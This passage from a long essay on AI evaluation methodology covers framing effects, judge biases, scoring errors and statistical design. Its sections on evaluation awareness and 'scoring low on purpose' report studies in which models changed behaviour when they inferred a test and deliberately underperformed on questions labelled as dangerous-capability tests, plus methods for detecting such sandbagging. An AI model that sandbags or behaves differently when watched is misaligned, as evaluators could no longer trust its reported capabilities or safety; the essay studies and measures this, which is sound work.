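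Most pairs of measures showed no reliable link, but models that were better at detecting tests were less resistant to the effects of safety framing, with a correlation of −0.79. Detection and changed behaviour may therefore be closely linked on some measures.

The direction of the behavioural effects was also unexpected. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests and recorded how often the models complied. Average compliance was 18.0% with no added statement, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Models behaving better because they were being watched would not explain the last result. Perhaps both statements made the request seem more serious. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in a few models, by 30 percentage points in one of them.

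The purpose a model infers for a test also matters. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (August 2026) ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests and sorted the runs by the statements in its reasoning about being tested.

| What the reasoning mentioned | Share of runs | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of its capabilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
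| A test of its safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |

The remaining runs mentioned both kinds of test, mentioned neither specifically, or were too short to grade. Some of the difference in the table could arise because different requests prompt different thoughts. When Zhuang and Aranguri compared the two kinds of thought on the same requests, the model complied 57.3% of the time after thinking of a capabilities test and 25.2% after thinking of a safety test. The gap ranged from 24 to 46 percentage points across three versions of the experiment, two of which altered the model's internal activity.

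To test for cause and effect, they inserted a short remark about being tested into reasoning that had not mentioned it. In their main comparison, compliance was 21.9 points higher when the remark described a test of following instructions than when it described a test of refusing, so the thought can influence the answer. But they chose the 55 requests because these produced the most evaluation awareness, so the percentages do not describe how the model responds to harmful requests in general.

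Revealing a test's purpose can change other kinds of answers as well. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, examined which pronouns six open models associated with physical attributes such as a moustache. Prompts that looked more like a gender-bias test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. Gao and Kreiss compare this to demand characteristics. However, some of their prompts asked for a "gendered pronoun" and others for a "word", which changes the question as well as revealing its purpose.

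These studies mainly measure whether a model complies or refuses, or which of several acceptable words it prefers, rather than what it perceives. A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, but being willing does not help a model that cannot tell which line is longer. The results are good evidence that awareness of a test can change what a model is willing to do, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it changes what the model extracts from a picture.

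### Scoring low on purpose

Evaluation awareness could lower a model's capability score if the model had a reason to do badly. Such deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, is a particular concern in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score can make a model look safe to release.

Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (*Propensities Please*, October 2026) gave Kimi K2.6, a large open model, ordinary data-analysis questions, either alone or with a note saying that they were a stand-in for a test of dangerous capabilities. Kimi underperformed on 43% of the questions with the note and on none of those without it.

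Kimi underperformed mainly when its reasoning accepted the label as true. This happened in 42% of attempts, and it underperformed in almost all of them. In half of the attempts, its reasoning expressed doubt about the label, and it nearly always answered honestly. After further training on invented documents that made the label more credible, Kimi underperformed on 96% of the labelled questions and still on none of the unlabelled ones.

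The experiment shows that a label can greatly lower a model's score while the questions, and the model's ability to answer them, stay the same. The 43% figure doesn't measure how often models sandbag on their own, because the researchers had told Kimi to pursue a hidden goal. They had first looked for models that would hide bad behaviour from evaluators without such an instruction and found none among 13 open models, though that search used tests of misbehaviour rather than ability.

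### The below-chance test

Clinical psychologists have a method for detecting patients who fake memory loss or other impairments. A patient who really cannot answer a multiple-choice question has to guess, and will sometimes be right. Someone who scores well below the guessing rate must know something about the right answers and be avoiding them.

For n questions with four options each, a guesser has a 1 in 4 chance on every question. The probability of getting k or fewer right is

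P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) (1/4)^i (3/4)^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i questions are right. On 100 questions, a guesser averages 25. The probability of scoring 20 or fewer is about 15%, so a score of 20 is weak evidence of anything. The probability is 1.1% for 15 or fewer and 0.5% for 14 or fewer, so an evaluator who wanted odds of less than 1 in 100 would look for a score of 14 or below.

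Short tests and long lists of options make the method much weaker. On ten four-option questions, random guessing would produce a score of zero 5.6% of the time. With two options per question, as in most clinical versions, this would happen 0.1% of the time. With ten options, it would take 44 wrong answers in a row to bring the probability of such a run by guessing below 1%.

The method also misses most faking. Cacioli notes that even people who are faking rarely score below chance. Someone who could get 90% and aims for 50% will not fall below the 25% expected from guessing.

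Cacioli tried the method on the three small models, which he told to do badly on questions with ten options. Each model answered questions in four subjects, and none of the 12 scores was significantly below the guessing rate of 10%. The lowest was 15.6%. Two models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, did worse by favouring certain positions in the list of options, choosing E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%.

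Favouring positions defeats the test because the position of an option says nothing about whether it is right. Suppose that correct answers are spread evenly over the ten positions and a model picks position j with probability qⱼ, whatever the question. Its expected score is

Σ qⱼ × 1/10 = 1/10,

since the probabilities add up to 1. A model that always chose E would score 10%, the same as one that guessed at random. To fall below that, it has to identify the correct answer at least some of the time and choose another. The models could do this to some extent. When Cacioli explicitly asked for unlikely answers instead, two of them scored as low as 2.4% and 3.0% in some subjects.

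The original test left open whether Llama-3-8B preferred those positions or the kind of answer that happened to be there. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), rotated the options so that every answer moved to a new position. The model chose E 51.2% of the time before the rotation and 49.9% after it. It scored 72.1% when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A, compared with an average of 38.0% when answering honestly.

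Position was not the only influence, though. The model chose E 72.1% of the time when E was correct, whereas position alone would have led it to choose E about half the time. The planned test of whether it kept the same letter on individual questions after the rotation was inconclusive. Only this model followed the instruction well enough to study.

Cacioli suggests checking how evenly a model spreads its answers over the positions, which requires no access to its internal activity. An uneven spread does not prove sandbagging, because models can produce one without deliberately underperforming, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B did on Gazak and colleagues' rotation questions. In spatial tests, a model can also score below chance without sandbagging, for example by answering from the wrong perspective, as Gemini 2.5 Pro probably did with the turned heads.

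## Expectations in the scoring of answers

A score can also change even if the model's answers stay the same. A program, another model or a person decides whether each answer is right, and that decision may depend on how the evaluator words the marking question or on what information the scorer has been given about the model.

### Right answers marked wrong

Many evaluators score answers with a program that looks for a fixed form. If the reference answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", a program that counts matching words gives only half marks. A prompt that leads the model to spell out numbers would then lower its score, even though the answers mean the same thing.

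Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of language models' apparent sensitivity to prompt wording arises in this way. They tested seven models (four small open ones and three from OpenAI and Google) on six text benchmarks, writing the questions in 12 templates. They then compared conventional scoring with scoring by a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the reference answer and the reply, and judged whether the reply matched the reference answer.

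On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma 2 9B scored anywhere from 25% to 90% with conventional scoring, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points, and with the judge it was 0.5. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, which must be a mistake, because 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can span at most about 2.5 points.)

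The judge also made the models' rankings more stable. The table shows the average correlation between rankings from different templates, where 1 means the order never changed.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

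The sixth benchmark, SimpleQA, had no conventional scoring program. On MATH, the program could recognise equivalent expressions and did as well as the judge, so a carefully written program may be enough.

In the first three rows, all multiple-choice tests, the two methods scored different things. Conventional scoring compared the probabilities the model gave to the options and ignored what it wrote, while the judge read the written reply. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model answer in its own words. NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, is a cleaner comparison because both methods scored written replies.

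Results still depended somewhat on the template when people did the marking. Three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The 12 answers were all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a hard science test. Changing the template therefore changed whether the model was right on about a quarter of the questions, even though average scores barely moved. Using "please" or "I order you" had much the same effect. The templates did not change the problems themselves, so these results do not account for the real changes in answers that come from redrawing a spatial task.

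### Asking a judge the opposite question

Judges can also be sensitive to wording. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, gave 14 judges pairs of opposite questions about the same text, such as "is the ANSWER truthful?" and "is the ANSWER not truthful?" The other pairs concerned toxic language, grammar, and whether a reply gave usable help with a prohibited goal. A consistent judge answers "yes" to exactly one question in each pair.

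Every judge gave contradictory answers on some pairs. GPT-5-mini had the lowest average rate, at 5.7% of pairs. When the researchers asked it the same question three times, its answers disagreed in only 0.8% of cases, so randomness explains little of its contradictions.

The study also measured each judge's lean, which is its share of "yes" answers minus 50%.

| Judge | Contradictory pairs | Lean towards "yes", in points |
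|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 66.3% | +0.2 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5% | −18.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | −1.4 |

All four LLaMA judges leaned towards "yes" and all four OpenAI judges towards "no", while the Qwen judges were mixed. If YY is the share of pairs with two "yes" answers and NN the share with two "no" answers, then

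lean = (YY − NN)/2.

Switching from one wording to the other changes the share of texts judged, for example, truthful or toxic by YY − NN, which is twice the lean. Across the four tasks, the change is about 36 points for Qwen 2.5 3B and 3 points for GPT-5. It is only 0.4 points for LLaMA 3.2 1B, but this judge contradicted itself on two thirds of the pairs, so its individual verdicts are close to worthless.

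The judges' explanations did not reveal the problem. In one case, GPT-5 answered "yes" when asked whether a reply gave concrete help with designing a violent video game, citing specific design elements in the reply. It also answered "yes" when asked whether the same reply avoided giving concrete help, explaining that the description was too general.

Hwang and colleagues tested only text, but the same check works for pictures. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that two older models, LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat, almost never changed their verdict on a spatial statement when "left" became "right". Used as a judge, such a model would accept a picture of a cup to the left of a plate even if the prompt had asked for the cup on the right.

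### What the scorer has heard about the model

Human raters have expectations about the models they score. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six GPT or Claude models after reading a web page about the model they would supposedly be using. A third read an accurate page, a third read about a better model than the one they got (the "oversold" group), and the rest read about a weaker one (the "undersold" group).

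Before using the model, and based only on the page, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the undersold group at 4.79. Everyone then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. The gap in ratings narrowed but did not close, even though the oversold group had worked with weaker models on average.

GPT-5 scored the participants' work. Quality rose by 0.44 standard deviations with each step up in the model's true level, while the description had no significant effect (0.14 per step, p = 0.276). However, the p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.4 for the description's effect, so that effect might have been moderate.

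Morabito and colleagues also looked at how much each person's ratings changed during the session. Whether the model had met the person's expectations predicted the change on both rating scales (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50), as did the person's growing confidence in working with it (0.47 and 0.36). The quality of the work did not predict the change on either scale (−0.01 and 0.11).

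These regressions are weaker evidence than the randomly assigned web pages. Someone who has just said that a model exceeded expectations will naturally rate it higher than before. Quality was also hard to measure. GPT-5's scores had an average correlation of only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed no better with one another. Such random error makes quality look less important than it is. The study is good evidence that a description can affect people's ratings after they have used a model, but it does not show that quality has no influence on those ratings.

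Model judges are also influenced by who they are told wrote a text. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), labelling a text as Claude's raised its scores and labelling it as Gemini's lowered them, regardless of who wrote it. False labels shifted preferences by up to 50 percentage points and could reverse a ranking. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that two judges preferred texts labelled as human-written to those labelled as model-written, and almost never mentioned the label when explaining their choice.

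### Marking pictures and imagined objects

A program can score an answer of "top" or "bottom" without a judge, but a spatial task may ask for a picture, a description or the name of an imagined object, which are harder to score this way. GenEval, a popular test of image generators, uses an object detector to draw a box around each object and compares the boxes' positions. This method can mark a correct picture of a suitcase under a table as wrong because the table's box overlaps the suitcase's too much.

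Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, had three people check each of the 553 images that eight generators produced for this test. The scores for four of the generators, in percent, were:

| Image generator | Program | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's scoring program ranked Gemini behind Bagel and Qwen-Image, while people ranked it first. The program's scores matched human judgements well when GenEval came out in 2023, but newer generators make images unlike those its detector was trained on. The total scores also cover colours and counting, so they do not show how much of the error was spatial.

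*EPIC* (2026) took 227 images from its own system that the GenEval program had marked as failures and had GPT-5.5 re-examine them. GPT-5.5 accepted 190. Re-examining only the failures can raise the system's score but never lower it, so a fair check would also include images that had passed.

Replacing the program with a vision-language judge introduces other scoring errors. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted errors in good answers, for example by changing "a book is under a table" to "a book is on top of a table". They tested four leading models of early 2026 as judges. When the judges scored written answers one at a time with the simplest prompt, 32–44% of the planted errors left the score unchanged. For generated pictures, the figure was 46–55%. Sometimes the judge mentioned the error in its explanation but did not lower the score.

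Even a changed score may not mean that the judge noticed the error. Khan and colleagues also made harmless changes, such as paraphrases, which should not have affected the scores. On written answers, the judges changed their scores after 56–68% of the errors and after 50–57% of the harmless changes, so much of the apparent error detection could be instability in the scoring.

The judge did better when shown both versions side by side, failing to prefer the correct written answer in only 13–23% of cases. But it also picked a winner in 82–87% of pairs with only harmless differences. Side-by-side comparison is therefore good at finding the better of two answers but poor at recognising when two models have done equally well.

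The choice of judge matters even for left–right layout, where *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) reports agreement scores (kappa) from 0.47 to 0.81 for four small judges. Some evaluators ask the judge several times. *Everything in Its Place* (2026), a spatial test for image generators, uses five rounds of voting on ten questions about each image. Voting helps if the judge is usually right. If the judge's errors are independent and it gets a question wrong 20% of the time, a majority of five is wrong about 6% of the time. But if it misreads a particular layout 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 68% of the time.

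Answers about imagined objects are harder to score. McCarty and Morales recruited 376 people to rate answers about shapes built from letters. These raters gave high marks to some answers that merely repeated the instructions, such as "bd" for a "b" pressed against a "d", even after the researchers had told them not to. The researchers therefore made their own ratings count for half of the score. This only partly solves the problem, because if the recruited raters gave "bd" a 5 and the researchers gave it a 1, it would get a 3, which is above the average human score of 2.85.

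The researchers also knew which object they had designed each item to produce, and they gave top marks more often than the recruited raters did. Their half of the score may therefore favour the intended answer over an equally good alternative. But they rated each distinct answer once, so "umbrella" earned the same mark for an item whether a person or a model gave it.

### Safeguards and their gaps

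Blind scoring hides from the scorer which model produced an answer and under which framing. This removes the effect of names, but the scorer may still recognise the model from its answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models judged sets of story requirements that models had picked from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. Under blind judging, the models' preference for their own work disappeared. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used written medical answers, even with the names hidden, judges favoured their own model's answers by an average of 1.24 places in a ranking. Revealing the names reduced this by only 0.09. The judges may have recognised their own style, or they may favour qualities that their model's answers tend to have, a preference that blinding cannot remove.

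Hiding the framing from the scorer is difficult because a reply to "think step by step" usually looks different from a one-word reply. Showing the scorer only the final answer helps when the reasoning does not count towards the mark. Evaluators also have to remove labels from every answer. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that judges often scored a text with an uninformative filename lower than the same text labelled as the work of a person or a model.

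Asking a judge both whether the cup is on the left and whether it is on the right exposes a tendency to say "yes" or "no", and averaging the two results cancels the effect of that tendency on the total. This check does not detect a judge that consistently misreads the picture. If the cup is on the right and the judge identifies it as on the left, it will answer "yes" to "left" and "no" to "right", and pass the check.

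Fixing the rubric (the marking rules) before seeing any answers prevents evaluators from choosing rules that favour the result they hoped for, but it doesn't guarantee that the rules are good. GenEval's rules stayed fixed while the images changed, and McCarty and Morales found the problem with "bd" only after the ratings came in. Adding a general rubric to the prompt often made Khan and colleagues' judges worse, but naming the specific qualities to assess made them better. Evaluators who have to change the rules midway can limit the damage by re-marking every answer under the new ones.

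Checking a sample by hand can reveal errors that the other safeguards miss, but only if they are common enough to appear in the sample. If the scorer is wrong on a share p of the answers, the probability that a random sample of n contains none of its errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a scorer gets 2% of answers wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of its errors. The errors may also be concentrated in one model or one framing, which would distort comparisons most, so evaluators need a sample from each model and each framing. The people who check the answers should not see the scorer's verdicts first, a precaution that Morabito and colleagues took. For tasks such as judging whether an acronym is funny, careful people will still disagree, and checking more answers will not settle who is right.

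## Inferring a capacity from scores under several framings

Suppose a model compares the lengths of two lines under ten framings, with the same drawings and scoring, and its scores range from 50% to 95%. Before saying whether the model can compare lines, an evaluator needs to decide what "can" means, judge which framings gave the model fair help, and work out how much of the range is due to chance.

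### What it means to have a capability

On the simplest definition, a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, object that this would count coincidental successes as capabilities. For example, a model told to output 57 whatever the question will get 23 + 34 right without adding the numbers.

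Harding and Sharadin therefore say that a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". A model is trying to compare two lines if that aim explains its output better than any other aim does. Trying in this sense does not require intentions or a mind.

They suggest testing whether the model is comparing the lines by changing the input in two ways. If it is, its answer should change when the evaluator makes one line longer, and stay the same when the evaluator rewords the question without changing its meaning. GPT-5 mostly failed the first part of this test on Sun and colleagues' size illusions, because it called nearly every pair equal.

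The condition also separates inability from unwillingness. Harding and Sharadin argue that safety training mostly changes how often a model tries to produce harmful text, and has little effect on its chance of success when it does try. Kimi K2.6's wrong answers on questions labelled as tests of dangerous capabilities fit this description, since the model answered the same kind of question honestly without the label.

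However, an evaluator using this test can mistake a failed attempt for no attempt. Suppose a model can't see differences below 5%. If one line grows by 2%, the model's answer will not change, and the evaluator will discard the item because the model did not appear to be trying. Discarding every such item removes the failures and leaves a nearly perfect score. Harding and Sharadin advise choosing the test in advance and being wary if a model tries on only a narrow range of items. An evaluator could also use large differences to check that the model is trying, then count every answer about small ones. If the model responds to no difference at all, its behaviour cannot show whether it tried and failed or did not try, and researchers may have to examine its internal workings.

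A harder case for the account is a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt can make it attempt a task. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but many people would say the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin's possible amendment requires the model to have a practically available action that would lead to success. An action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out.

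The account requires only that a system succeed under one set of conditions, so a failure under another framing does not count against the capability. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) builds on this account but puts more weight on success across varied conditions. In its example, a robot has robust navigation abilities only if it finds its way consistently in different environments and lighting, and with different obstacles.

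The two requirements conflict less once the evaluator has named the capability being tested. In Kaesberg and colleagues' path puzzles, a drawing with labels in every cell is suitable for testing whether a model can plan a path, but not whether it can read an unlabelled drawing, because the labels supply much of the information it would otherwise have to get from the drawing. For testing what a model can do in a particular product, the suitable conditions are those that the product's users could create.

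Other definitions average over framings. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if a model's average performance over a range of questions and prompts is significantly above a baseline and holds up under small rewordings. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar items. Suppose a model scores 95% under two framings and 50%, the guessing rate, under eight. Its average of 59% makes it look barely able to do the task, although it does it well under two framings. Adding more bad framings would lower the average further without changing the model. The average measures typical performance well, but Harding and Sharadin's definition is closer to what people mean by "can".

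### Which aids count as elicitation?

Evaluators who look for conditions that suit a model can always raise its score by giving it more help. The table lists kinds of help they could give a model when asking it which of two lines is longer.

| Aid | Example | What a higher score is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer instruction | "Compare the black lines, not the arrowheads" | The model can compare the lines |
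| Method | "Estimate each length before you answer" | It can compare them when told how |
| Worked examples | Other pairs of lines, with answers | It can compare them, or can learn to from a few examples |
| Facts about the item | The coordinates of the lines' ends | It can calculate lengths from coordinates |
| The answer | "The top line is longer" | It can repeat a statement |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on 1,000 other pairs | Disputed |

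An instruction that is the same for every item cannot tell the model which answer goes with which drawing, so the model has to get that from the drawing, whereas a hint written for one item can point to that item's answer. If such hints are right 80% of the time, a model that ignores the drawings and follows the hints will score 80%. The evaluator would then be measuring information that came from the hints, so an aid that carries information about an item's answer cannot count as eliciting the ability to find that answer.

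An aid that does part of a task for a model can still help to elicit the model's other abilities. When Shi and colleagues gave models the exact positions of objects, the scores were little evidence of whether the models could locate objects, but good evidence of what they could do once they knew the locations. An evaluator can measure how much of the answer an aid gives away by supplying the aid without the picture and seeing how far the score rises above the guessing rate.

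A fixed instruction can also inflate a model's score if the correct answers are unbalanced. Sun and colleagues' benchmark has ten altered images for each original, so an instruction that made a model always answer "not equal" would produce a score of 91% if every image counted equally. Using equal numbers of each answer prevents this.

### Does fine-tuning reveal a capacity or create one?

Fine-tuning normally uses items that aren't in the test, so it need not reveal the answers. But it changes the model, and Harding and Sharadin treat the result as a different one. They do accept that if very little training produces an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it.

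Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same score before training, and that both scores can rise with more data. They propose measuring how much the model has to learn. Before training on each example, the model predicts the answer, and the cost of that answer in bits is low if the model gave it a high probability and high if it did not. The measure is

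EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − nL,

where ℓᵢ is the cost of the i-th answer, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average cost per answer on new items.

Suppose two models start by guessing on two-option questions, a loss of 1 bit per answer, and finish at a loss of 0.1 bits after 1,000 examples. One improves abruptly after 20 examples, so its EDL is 20 × 1 + 980 × 0.1 − 1,000 × 0.1 = 18 bits. The other improves steadily throughout training, with an average loss of 0.55 bits, so its EDL is 1,000 × 0.55 − 1,000 × 0.1 = 450 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the second model had to absorb 25 times as much information, so the first is more likely to have had the ability already.

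A small number of bits does not prove that the model already had the capacity, though. Donoway and colleagues note that learning the answer format also produces rapid early improvement, and that one example can sometimes rule out many possible rules.

Light training often supplies too little information to create an ability, which is the best argument that it reveals abilities the model already had. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) found that programs of a few kilobytes could adapt pre-trained models to perform well at translation, mathematical reasoning and following instructions. A few kilobytes is a page or two of text, far too little to teach a language, so the models must already have contained most of what they needed.

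This argument is weaker for simple spatial tasks because their rules are short. A thousand answers to two-option questions contain at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, but that is enough to specify a rule such as "if the red dots are to the right of the blue ones, answer left". In Gazak and colleagues' training on Sophon, the original models already represented the direction of a shift. The training connected that representation to the answer, but too narrowly to count as a general ability to judge direction, so it fits neither description neatly. A useful check would be to give the same training to an earlier, less trained version of the model. If that version learnt just as quickly, the training itself probably taught the task.

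Another common argument is that the original model must have had an ability if it sometimes gave the right answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which is about reinforcement learning, guards against lucky guesses by requiring the probability of success to exceed a threshold. The threshold matters a lot when a question has few options. With two options, a model guessing at random has a 99.998% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts.

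When judging the risk of misuse, it may not matter whether a small amount of training revealed an ability or created it, because people with few resources could obtain it either way.

### More items or more framings?

Once the evaluator has chosen a set of fair framings, the model can answer the same n items under each of F framings. The variance of its average score is then

s_f²/F + s_i²/n + s_fi²/(nF).

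Here s_f, the framing spread, is the standard deviation of the model's true accuracy across framings. s_i reflects differences in difficulty between items, and s_fi covers everything that affects a particular item under a particular framing, including chance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a longer version of this formula, with extra terms for judges, sampling settings and repeated runs.

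Only the first term is unaffected by the number of items. The table shows the standard error when s_f is 6 percentage points, s_i is 40 and s_fi is 28, which are plausible values for a model that gets about 60% of the items right.

| Framings | Items | Answers needed | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 6.2 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.0 |
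| 9 | 100 | 900 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 900 | 8,100 | 2.4 |
| 9 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.0 |

With one framing, the error never falls below 6 points, however many items the evaluator adds. Using nine framings lowers that minimum to 6/√9 = 2 points, so 900 answers give a considerably better estimate when they come from 100 items under each of nine framings than from 900 items under one.

A confidence interval computed from one framing becomes more misleading as the test grows, because it narrows around that framing's result. Messing showed this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model answers. Intervals based on one prompt and one model judge should have contained the overall average 95% of the time, but with 2,000 comparisons they contained it only 78% of the time. Both the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt contributed to this shortfall.

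The size of s_f depends on which framings the evaluator allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across Messing's four wordings, which implies a standard deviation of less than 1 point. At least at first, adding questions would improve that estimate more than adding wordings. A fifth wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded that wording under the rule that every version must keep the same task, answer format, reasoning level and scoring.

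*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) instead treats step-by-step prompts as one sample from the range of strategies that people commonly use. Both approaches are reasonable, but their results apply to different sets of framings. If the test is about which line is longer, "Which line looks longer?" belongs in neither set because it changes the problem.

Evaluators also need to allow for chance when they estimate s_f. Scores under different framings have a variance of s_f² + s_fi²/n, so with 100 items and the values above, their standard deviation would be 2.8 points even if framing made no difference on average. A few framings give only a rough estimate of s_f. If nine framings produce an estimate of 6 points and their effects follow a normal curve, the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 11 points.

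A framing biases a comparison between two models if it helps one more than the other. Messing found such an effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on computer tasks. The framing there was the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Changing the harness shifted each model's score by about 3.5 points more or less than it shifted the other models' scores. When two models are compared on one harness, the standard error of the difference between their scores is therefore at least √2 × 3.5 = 4.9 points, so a gap of less than about 10 points might disappear on another harness. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, but none was clearly separated once Messing included the variation between harnesses.

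The same limit applies to judges. Anand (2026) shows in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that adding questions cannot reduce the error from one judge favouring particular systems. Reducing this error requires more judges or a better marking procedure.

### Reporting the best prompt

Trying several framings creates a different error if the evaluator reports only the highest score. Suppose ten prompts are equivalent and the model's true accuracy is 60% with each. On 100 items, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 points. The highest of ten independent results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the best prompt will appear to score

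60 + 1.54 × 4.9 ≈ 67.5%.

The worst prompt will appear to score about 52.5%, so we should expect a 15-point gap between the best and worst prompts from chance alone.

That calculation assumes each prompt has its own items. If all ten prompts use the same 100 items, an easy set raises every score and gives no prompt an advantage. Only s_fi affects the ranking, and the average bias becomes 1.54 × s_fi/√n. With s_fi at 28 points, the best prompt would appear to score about 64.3%. If the model got exactly the same items right under every prompt, there would be no bias. But all ten scores could still be too high or too low because the shared set happened to be easy or hard.

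The bias is larger when a program keeps rewriting a prompt and testing it on the same items. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time. The best version replaced the current one if it scored higher. The final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on unused items when the versions were tested on 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when they were tested on 256.

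Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tested eleven open models on university-level questions in mathematics and law. The best prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. This gap probably overstates the bias, because some of it may be a real advantage of the best prompt over the others. The reference is a weighted average of the scores of the prompts that reached the final shortlist, and the weights are nearly equal. A prompt that scores 40% gets only about 11% more weight than one that scores 30%.

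This kind of inflation can be unintentional. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined models that turn text into lists of numbers for search, and found that most of their published scores were above the median for plausible prompts. The paper notes that a developer may just report the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends correcting this bias by choosing the prompt on one set of items and scoring it on another. The luck that helped a prompt win does not carry over to new items, so the expected score in the example above returns to 60%. The new score still has ordinary sampling error. When Hu and Tang used 64 fresh items to measure how much the rewriting had helped, the average bias disappeared, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. An evaluator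 who changes the prompt after a disappointing result on the fresh items has started selecting on them too, so they are no longer fresh.

### Mean, best and worst

The mean score across framings estimates how well the model will do for someone who picks a reasonable framing without tuning it, but only if the framings tested resemble those that people use. Averaging the scores from Kaesberg and colleagues' drawings would not give a useful estimate, because they designed the drawings to add help step by step.

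The highest score across framings, measured on fresh items, is the one to use when judging what the model can do. It most closely matches Harding and Sharadin's definition and is the most relevant to misuse, since a determined user will look for a prompt that works. It is only a lower limit, because nobody has tried every framing. For the same reason, Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models under the conditions that suit each one best, as long as the model is still trying to do the task.

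The worst score is useful for judging how badly a model could do under an unlucky choice of words. Measuring it also requires fresh items. It tends to fall as the evaluator tries more framings, so a worst score from 50 framings is not comparable with one from five. The score that 90% of framings exceed is more stable.

Counting an item as solved if the model gets it right under at least one framing gives too much credit for guessing. With ten framings and two answer options, a model that guessed at random every time would score about 99.9%.

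### Crossing framings with controls and difficulty

A single score for each framing, however carefully measured, does not reveal what the framing changed. To find that out, an evaluator can vary the framing, the figure and the difficulty together. For the Müller-Lyer illusion, the design might have:

- two kinds of framing, such as a plain question and one that adds "most models get this wrong", with nine paraphrases of each
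- three figures: one with fins that favour the top line, one with fins that favour the bottom line, and a control image without fins
- nine length differences, with either line longer by 2%, 5%, 20% or 50%, and one pair of equal lines
- 20 drawings of each combination of figure and length difference.

This requires 9,720 answers per model, about 2% of the number that Watanabe collected. The paraphrases are necessary because the scores for a single wording of each kind could differ by chance. If s_f is 6 points, the standard error of the difference between the two kinds is at least 8.5 points with one paraphrase of each and at least 2.8 points with nine.

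The model has to answer "top" or "bottom". Leaving out "same" stops it from scoring well by recalling that the lines in the famous figure are equal. The evaluator then fits a curve to the answers for each framing:

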